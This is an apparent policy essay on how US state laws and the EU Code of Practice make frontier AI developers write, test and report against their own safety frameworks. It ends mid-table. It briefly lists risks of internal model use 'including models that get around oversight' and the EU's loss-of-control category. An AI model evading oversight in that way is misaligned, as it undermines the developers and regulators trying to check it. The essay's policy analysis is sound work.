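# Compliance-Based Governance of AI Developers: How Reporting and Testing Duties Hand Public Regulatory Work to Companies

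## What compliance-based governance is and how AI law came to use it

Compliance-based governance is a form of regulation in which a company does the first round of rule-writing, testing, monitoring and reporting, and the state checks that it did so. Food and chemical plants have operated under such rules for decades. Since 2025, compliance-based governance has also become the main way American states and the European Union regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law, and the EU's AI Act applies a related scheme to "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks.

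Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a very large model and wants to release it in California. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, the company must write and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In the framework, the company itself defines the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. It then tests the model against its own definition and decides whether to go ahead. By release day it must post a summary of what it found. If it uses its models internally, it must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of that use, normally every three months. If it discovers a critical safety incident, the law's term for certain grave events involving a model, it has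 15 days to tell the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority when people face imminent death or serious injury.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists these duties in a 34-point summary. It includes no step in which an official approves the framework, runs a test or signs off on a release. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but officials have no duty to examine anything about the model before such a report arrives, and one may never arrive.

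### Five tasks and who does them

California has here delegated to a private body work that officials would otherwise do. The extent of the delegation is easier to see if regulation is divided into five tasks: setting the standard, testing the product against it, monitoring what happens in use, correcting and punishing failures, and informing the public. Restaurant hygiene in many cities comes close to direct regulation, with officials doing nearly all of this. The health department writes the code, sends the inspectors, closes bad kitchens and posts the grades. At the other extreme, under pure self-regulation, the industry does everything.

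| Task | Direct regulation | Compliance-based governance | Pure self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Legislature or agency | The firm, on topics that the law lists | The firm or its trade body, if it wishes |
| Testing | Officials or state laboratories | The firm, sometimes with outside testers it selects | The firm, if it wishes |
| Monitoring | Inspectors | The firm, which must report certain events to the state | The firm |
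| Correcting and punishing | Agency orders changes; agency or court imposes fines | The firm corrects; the state can seek penalties for missing reports, false statements or broken commitments | The firm, its customers or its trade body |
| Informing the public | Agency publishes its findings | The firm publishes, with redactions; the agency may add anonymized totals | The firm, as much as it likes |

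Few regimes fit entirely in one column, and the middle column covers a wide range. A law that requires an outside audit is still compliance-based, but it gives the state much more information than a law that relies on the company's own account. Punishment is the task the state delegates least, but the AI laws mostly penalize paperwork failures and broken commitments, and leave the harm itself to other laws.

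### Management-based regulation and enforced self-regulation

Scholars call the technique at the center of these laws management-based regulation. Its standard description comes from Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. A rule can regulate actions, by requiring a factory to install a particular filter. It can regulate results, by capping the factory's emissions and letting it choose how to meet the cap. Or it can regulate planning, by requiring the factory to study where leaks could start, write a plan to prevent them and keep records of how it followed the plan, while leaving the plan's contents to the factory.

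Coglianese and Lazer thought that planning rules suit industries whose firms differ a lot from one another and whose results an agency cannot easily measure. Variety is a weak argument for such rules in frontier AI, where the firms are few and build broadly similar things, but the difficulty of measurement is a much stronger one. The state laws aim to prevent a catastrophe, which they define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Legislatures are left with planning rules because an agency cannot check performance by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, and there is no agreed safety technique, equivalent to the filter, to mandate.

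Coglianese and Lazer recognized that when nobody can measure results well, it is also hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. A food inspector who reads a meat plant's hazard plan can use a century of microbiology to check whether a given cooking temperature kills salmonella. An official who reads an AI developer's framework has much less science to rely on. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". The difficulty of measuring results therefore makes planning rules attractive for AI but also weakens the state's ability to police them.

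In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a tougher arrangement called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, which a public agency either approves or sends back as too weak. The company's compliance staff then do most of the daily policing, the agency audits their work, and the company faces legal penalties if it breaks its own rules.

The American AI laws include the first and last steps of this sequence but leave out agency approval. Large developers must write a framework, and under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because precise and demanding ones give the attorney general more to enforce and no official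 has the power to send a vague framework back. New York's new oversight office may make rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks, but the statute itself requires only that they publish them.

### Why govern through the firm

The reason usually given first for leaving this work to companies is that they know more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the law as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". The developer has the model, its training records, the engineers who built it and the computers needed to run it at scale. An official who wanted to test the model would have to ask the company for most of these.

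The other standard argument is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for this reason. A statute that named a particular safety test would bind developers to that test until the legislature changed it, whereas a developer can rewrite its own framework in a week.

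This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute but a weaker reason to let the company supply it, since an agency with rule-making power could also move faster than a legislature. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have used rule-making on one narrow point, by letting the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly committee, the final version removed that power and instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature in a yearly report. That change is hard to explain if keeping up with the technology was the overriding concern.

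The size and background of the agencies are another reason to have developers examine their own models. California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency management offices, whose work developed around fires, floods and storms. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. A state starting with agencies like these cannot quickly staff a laboratory able to examine frontier models. It is less clear how much this limits states in practice. New York and Illinois both charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of running the law, and these companies are among the richest in the world, so legislatures could charge them for a larger office too.

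Ziosi and colleagues add a subtler reason, which they call an evidence dilemma. A state that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting too long leaves the public exposed to serious risks. They argue that SB 53 eases this problem by making companies disclose evidence now, so that later rules can be based on it. The strength of this argument depends on how candid and comparable the disclosures are, and without a common standard, companies can make disclosures that are neither.

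Some lawyers also see a political attraction. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois statute with federal securities law, in that the state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge the models, on the principle of "buyer beware". The comparison helps to explain why such laws can pass where stricter ones fail, but it fits the risks badly. An investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to invest, whereas someone injured by an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer, and reading its framework would not have protected them.

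The main worry about this arrangement is that the developer profits from finding its own product safe. It decides what counts as dangerous, how hard to look for it, how to read an ambiguous result and whether to release. A finding of danger can delay an expensive product while competitors ship theirs. Even without lying, testers who believe in their product and have a launch date can stop looking a little early, and the published summary will still accurately describe everything they did. Companies have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster would ruin their reputation and invite lawsuits. But most of the harm from a disaster on the scale these laws contemplate would fall on other people, so a company has less reason for caution than the public does.

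Before any of the state laws took effect, there was already evidence that companies left to themselves disclose unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled norms for transparency in the industry. New York's legislature similarly found in the RAISE Act that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, but that not all of them gave information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. It therefore made disclosure compulsory. Compulsory disclosure addresses companies that say too little, but it does not by itself ensure that companies examine themselves rigorously.

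### From voluntary promises to statute

American policy began with self-regulation. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. All five regulatory tasks stayed with the companies, which would have faced little beyond embarrassment if they broke a promise.

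President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, turned part of this into a duty. Companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) had to tell the federal government about their training activities, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The companies still ran the tests themselves, and the order set no standard for passing them. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but all three state laws use the same threshold.

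California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut such a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how people used them. The law that Newsom signed a year later also singles out models by size, and adds a test based on the developer's revenue. The two differ mainly in what a covered company must do, so the objection about size cannot fully explain the veto.

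In the same month as the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on governing AI. Their working group published its report in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill and organized its advice around "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan had made familiar in arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. For AI, this meant relying on developers for expertise and for information about their own systems, while giving others the means to check what developers disclose. The group recommended independent third-party assessments, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. It drew partly on the history of consumer products and energy, where it saw the benefit of combining industry expertise with strong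 independent checks.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, sought to put these recommendations into law, but the legislature kept more of the trust half than of the verification half. At one stage the bill required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols. The Assembly committee explained that this requirement would start only in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final version dropped it, which the committee described as one of several concessions to opponents. Others raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments of internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it) with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The committee called what remained "a very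 light-touch approach". Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported.

Ziosi and colleagues are more generous, and describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. The law does give the state incident reports, protected disclosures from employees and the power to seek penalties, which is more than it had. But independent checks of the model or the records depend largely on what the developer chooses to arrange. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

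New York made the same change in less time. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) comparison from that summer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment removed the ban on risky releases and replaced the original article with a new one, much of which matches SB 53 word for word. A large developer still may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns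 With California on Frontier AI Laws*, called the remaining differences between the states minor but meaningful.

Illinois then restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The Center describes the three laws as an apparently deliberate set, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation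 of frontier AI.

That opposition could still undo the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. As of early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it.

### Who the laws cover

The three states use the same two-step test. In the first step, a company becomes a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under all three laws, the duties can apply before a company has a product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, notes that the California definition includes companies that have "initiated the training" of such a model. The New York and Illinois laws also state that later rounds of training count toward the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25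 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

The second step is revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and owes the full set of duties, including the framework. Other frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic notice about each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but no risk assessment. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train one of the most powerful models in the world, sell almost nothing and owe only the lighter duties. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to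 large developers, so such a laboratory would not face them.

Any line of this kind will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes a choice between burdening relatively benign models and setting the definition too narrowly. Computing power is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it only approximates what a model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. California uses the Department of Technology's annual review to address this, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

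The EU set its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold carry "systemic risk" and adds duties to assess and reduce it. A company may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may designate smaller models as carrying systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source models.

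The duties in Illinois's frontier AI law begin in two stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the filing and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms the split. The New York State Senate's current text of the RAISE Act has a single start date.

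| Law | Start date | Who is covered | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general also receives whistleblower disclosures |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Same computing and revenue thresholds | New office within the Department of Financial Services |
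| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 for filing with the state and whistleblower protection; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | Same computing and revenue thresholds | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident and audit reports also go to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties where a model has systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | The European Commission's AI Office and, for serious incidents, national authorities where appropriate |

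## Safety rules that developers write for themselves

The American laws hand over standard-setting to companies more completely than any of the other four regulatory tasks. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, the part of SB 53 that requires a safety framework, lists ten topics that the framework must cover. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the statute leaves it to the company to decide what that approach is.

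| What the framework must describe | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practices | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie, and what evidence shows that a model has crossed one |
| Mitigations | Which safeguards to apply, and how strong they must be |
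| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews, and what finding would stop a release |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to invite, how often and with what access |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs a new report |
| Security of unreleased model weights | What kind of attacker to defend against |
| Response to critical safety incidents | How to look for incidents, and who acts on them |
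| Internal governance | Who is responsible, and with what authority |
| Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | How much internal use to allow, and under what monitoring |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that a July 2025 draft "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The enacted list does not prescribe any either, and it omits three of the draft's requirements. The draft would have required a company to describe its procedures "in specific detail", to state how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments, and to publish its reasons for going ahead with a release that would pose a catastrophic risk.

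In its findings, the California legislature declares a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI legislation. The statute makes reporting mandatory, but it standardizes only the topics that a framework must cover. Two companies' frameworks can cover all ten topics and still give a reader no way to compare the risks that the companies accept.

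### How a company's text becomes law

California's attorney general, like New York's, can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that violates its own framework. A company now breaks the law if it promises to run a certain test before every release and then skips it.

The statute is stricter about broken commitments than about false statements. It prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but excuses claims made reasonably and in good faith. It contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly tried to finish a promised test but ran out of time before launch has still violated the statute, although the severity of the violation affects the penalty.

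The company can redact the public version where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A threshold for biological risk could plausibly qualify, since a precise description of the test might help someone build a weapon.

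The company can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material". It also doesn't require the new version to be as protective as the old one, or require anyone outside the company to agree to it.

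The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company could weaken a safeguard requirement on March 1, release a model under the weaker requirement on March 5, and publish the amended framework on March 31. An attentive reader might notice the change in the summary of risk assessments due at release, but only if the summary is detailed enough. The statute does not specify whether the company is bound by the old text while it remains on the website.

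The amendment rule prevents companies from quietly rewriting their frameworks, because they must publish each material change and give a reason for it. A company that keeps weakening its framework will build up an unflattering public record. But the law sets no test for the reason, so saying that competitors have already released something similar would satisfy the wording as well as citing new scientific evidence.

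### Two thresholds for the same danger

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, each worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Alder's framework defines a model as dangerous if novices using it complete at least 1.5 times as many steps of a mock laboratory procedure as novices using only a search engine. Alder promises not to release such a model until its safeguards block 99 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests. Birch's framework defines a model as dangerous if a senior committee, weighing all the evidence, judges that it would "substantially increase" the chance of a successful attack. Birch promises "appropriate safeguards" for such a model.

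Both companies have defined a threshold, described how they assess it and explained what happens if a model crosses it. California's list requires nothing more specific, so both can make a good case that they comply.

Now suppose that both companies train equally capable models and run the same experiment. Novices complete 12 steps with either model and 7 with a search engine, a ratio of about 1.7. Each company's safeguards block 97 percent of 1,000 harmful requests. Alder has crossed its threshold and missed its safeguard target. If it releases the model, the attorney general can prove a violation with the framework and the test results. Birch's committee notes that the mock procedure left out the hardest steps of making a weapon, concludes that the increase in risk is not substantial, and approves the release. To prove a violation by Birch, the attorney general would have to show that the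 committee failed to exercise a judgment that the framework left entirely to it.

Both models pose the same danger to the public, but only Alder has broken the law. Alder can comply either by delaying the launch and improving the safeguards, which was the purpose of its promise, or by lowering the target to 95 percent and publishing a justification within 30 days. Birch doesn't have to do either, so a lawyer advising a third company would probably recommend Birch's wording.

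It is hard to say how strong this incentive is in practice. A strict framework can attract cautious customers and safety-minded staff. The maximum penalty in California, $1 million per violation, is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so it gives a company little reason either to weaken its promises or to keep them. A delayed product or a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules probably matters more, and Alder is far more exposed to both.

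Birch does run one risk, because the attorney general can also act against a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" and could argue that Birch's framework is too thin to describe a threshold. It is hard to decide how much description is enough, and Coglianese and Lazer saw the same problem in telling good plans from bad ones. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

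### What New York and Illinois change

New York's and Illinois's laws repeat California's ten topics, the annual review and the 30-day rule. But the New York State Senate text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. This small change could matter a good deal, because Birch would find "appropriate safeguards" harder to defend as a detailed description. New York's oversight office could also use its rule-making power to define "in detail", whereas California's statute gives no agency comparable power over a framework's contents.

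Illinois's SB 315 returns to California's word "approaches". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 also requires large developers to provide their release summaries in machine-readable form, which should make companies easier to compare. Its annual audit will test whether a developer complied with the framework duties. An auditor can check Alder's 99 percent against a record of test results, but can do little more with Birch's framework than confirm that the committee met. Unless auditors also criticize vague frameworks, the audit will make precise promises even riskier.

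Morrison Foerster advises developers to start from the materials they prepared for California and New York. If companies publish one framework for all three states, New York's "in detail" standard will become the practical minimum from January 2027.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union put a third document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, between the general duties in its AI Act and each company's own plan. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, published on July 10, 2025, with input from companies and other interested groups, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI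 code of practice* reported. It is odd for a regulator to promote a safety rule in those terms. Still, a company has less control over a common text it contributes to than over one it writes itself.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

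Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in the Act either way. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets them, and the Commission will focus on whether it follows the Code. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi adds that signatories were expected to face smaller fines. The Code therefore influences even the companies that reject it, because their own measures are judged against it.

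The safety chapter lets each signatory write its own framework but limits its discretion in some areas. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must define its risk tiers in measurable terms tied to what a model can do. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. Birch's "substantially increase" would not qualify as a measurable tier. But Birch could set a very high numerical threshold and still comply, because each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable.

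The two systems also differ in who sees the framework. California requires companies to publish it, with redactions allowed, but doesn't require them to send the full text to any official. Under the Code, the regulator receives the full text, while the public may get only a summary. The European arrangement looks better for checking whether a biological threshold makes sense, because a specialist in the AI Office can read passages that a company would redact on its website. That advantage depends on the AI Office having such specialists and on their willingness to object.

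A signatory can't amend the Code the way a California developer can amend its framework. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and signatories decide whether to sign the new version. They can also withdraw at any time, though the duties in the Act would still apply to them. The Commission made early adherence easier by promising in its FAQ not to treat a company as having broken its commitments merely because it had not implemented all of them immediately after signing. The Commission's enforcement powers include demanding information, accessing models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

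### How companies have revised their frameworks

Companies rewrote their frameworks several times in 2025 and 2026, and not always to make them stricter. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of risks the framework tracked. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added the closely related risk of harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

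No American law constrained either revision, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Google had signed the EU Code by September, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Anthropic's revisions came closer to testing the California law. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework written for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February 2026 it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a more capable model safe. The 30-day rule applied to that change only if the voluntary policy also counts as a "frontier AI framework" under the statute. Even then, the law could have required Anthropic only to publish the text and a justification, and it published both.

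Keeping two documents is a sensible response to the incentive Alder faces. A company can put its ambitions in a voluntary policy and promise the attorney general only what it is confident of delivering. The public may then read the voluntary policy and assume it is legally binding. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, since it also covers what a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

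### Whether required plans change behavior

The best evidence that required planning can work comes from chemical pollution. During the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made manufacturers examine their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. Other states had no such laws, so *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) could compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not, using repeated observations of just over 31,000 plants.

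Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process or a material. Following the same plants over time helps separate the laws' effect from nationwide trends, but it does not fully rule out other differences in the states that adopt such laws, such as stricter inspectors or greener voters.

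The effect may not last without renewed effort. A separate study, *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?*, followed plants that voluntarily adopted prevention techniques between 1991 and 2001. The reductions were substantial but faded within four to five years, although plants that kept adopting new techniques settled at lower emissions. Because these plants acted by choice, we cannot infer from the study how long the effect of a legal mandate lasts. The results still suggest that plans need regular, serious revision, which SB 53's annual review "as appropriate" does not guarantee.

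Pollution is also hard to measure because plants report their own releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. A fall in the figures could mean less pollution or less candid reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. AI regulators have even less to verify, since catastrophic risk, unlike pollution, isn't a physical quantity that can be measured.

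Coglianese and Nash reviewed evidence of this kind in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* and concluded that management-based strategies can improve results, but not reliably or strongly enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The features they identified as affecting how well such rules work include whether a firm must carry out its plan as well as write it, how specific the standards are, what outsiders get to see, and whether anyone audits the firm. SB 53 does well on the first, since it requires developers to implement and comply with their frameworks. It is weak on specific standards, gives outsiders a redacted text, and requires no audit.

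The results are mixed partly because firms differ in how much they care. Coglianese and Nash describe work by Robert Kagan and others on pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kagan sorted managers into five types, from "true believers" who go beyond the law to "environmental laggards" who resist even their basic legal duties. A planning rule requires the same document from both. The believer was probably planning already, and the laggard can hire a consultant to write a respectable plan. Such a rule may have the most effect on the companies in between, which would take a risk seriously once somebody made them look at it.

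For AI companies, the closest evidence concerns promises that carried no penalty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 2023 commitments, which 16 companies eventually signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company arranged outside testing or ran a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024.

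The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Scores were weakest on security for model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. The abstract gives the average for this area as 17 percent, but the results section gives 22.9 percent. The higher figure cannot be right, because eleven zeros and five scores of at most two-thirds average no more than 21 percent.

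A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, which marks sound and images as AI-generated, partly because companies without models that produce sound or images passed automatically.

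The more useful lesson for the state laws is that the promises were hard to interpret. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, nearly a quarter, and the researchers blamed much of this on vague wording. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", but nobody had defined what would count. An attorney general enforcing a framework worded this vaguely would have the same difficulty, and the company's lawyers would argue for the most generous reading.

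SB 53 would change some of those scores. Weight security is one of the ten topics a large developer must now address, so omitting it is a violation. The published text may still reveal little, because the company is allowed to redact it on cybersecurity grounds.

### Compliance on paper

Critics of this style of regulation fear that paperwork will replace safety. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory behind this worry in her studies of American civil rights law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The law banned discrimination at work without saying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Most troublingly, the regulated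 firms ended up shaping what the law meant.

The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman found a similar pattern in data protection. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that companies had turned privacy law into impact assessments, checklists and audit trails. Compliance staff and outside vendors, who often saw the law as a way to limit corporate risk, decided what those documents should contain. A company could complete all of them and still collect as much personal data as before.

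Frontier AI law is even more open to this problem. Civil rights law at least banned discrimination, so a worker could argue that an employer's policies, however good on paper, had failed to prevent it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level, so for most purposes the company's own framework is the legal standard of safety. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticizes what the law provides as "disclosure of intentions". Its ratings of the law depend on its own list of principles, but that description is fair to the framework taken alone. It is less fair to the release summaries, which have to include results.

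Defenders of the laws can reply that a published rule gives people something to enforce. An employee who sees a company skip a promised test can now report a violation of a specific sentence, whereas before 2026 the employee could complain only that the company had broken its word. Journalists and researchers can compare versions of the rules and ask why a promise disappeared. Written commitments can also help a safety team in an argument about a launch date, because the team can tell the chief executive that releasing early would be illegal. The companies Edelman and Waldman studied had internal policies too, but the laws those companies faced did not generally make breaking an internal policy a violation in itself.

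This reply works for Alder but not for Birch. Employees, auditors and prosecutors can all use a framework that requires a named result on a named test before release. A framework under which senior staff will consider the evidence and act appropriately gives them almost nothing to use, and the company can follow it perfectly while taking any risk it likes. The laws thus depend most on specific commitments while giving companies a reason to avoid them. New York's "in detail" wording and the EU's measurable tiers counter that incentive, and a December 2026 proposal in California for state-set standards would go further. Without such an outside minimum, the companies most willing to bind themselves will carry most of the legal risk.

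## Who tests the models and who judges the results

Alder, the imaginary developer with the strict framework, promised to hold back any model that made novices 1.5 times as good at a mock laboratory procedure. Under California's law, Alder itself does nearly all the work needed for that promise to protect anyone: deciding that biological weapons are worth testing for, designing the procedure, running it with real novices, setting the ratio that counts as too high, deciding whether to release the model, and telling the public or the state what happened.

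Testers make choices that the final number doesn't show. In the earlier example, Alder's novices completed 12 steps with the unrestricted model and 7 with a search engine, a ratio of about 1.7. Suppose the testers had instead used the public version, which refuses many questions about biology, and the novices had completed only 8 steps. The ratio would fall to about 1.1 and the model would pass. Both results would be accurate, but the first estimates what a determined person could do after defeating the safeguards, and the second estimates what an ordinary customer could do today.

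Giving the novices two days instead of two weeks, or denying them software tools that real attackers could use, would also lower the score. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". A company that does little elicitation will get a lower and more convenient score, and may not realize how much of the model's ability it has missed.

### Six steps under three systems

California, the European Union and the federal government divide the work of testing and judging models differently. The EU column below covers companies that signed the Code of Practice, and the federal column covers the voluntary scheme President Trump ordered in June 2026.

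| Step | California SB 53 | EU rules for models with systemic risk | Federal track |
|---|---|---|---|
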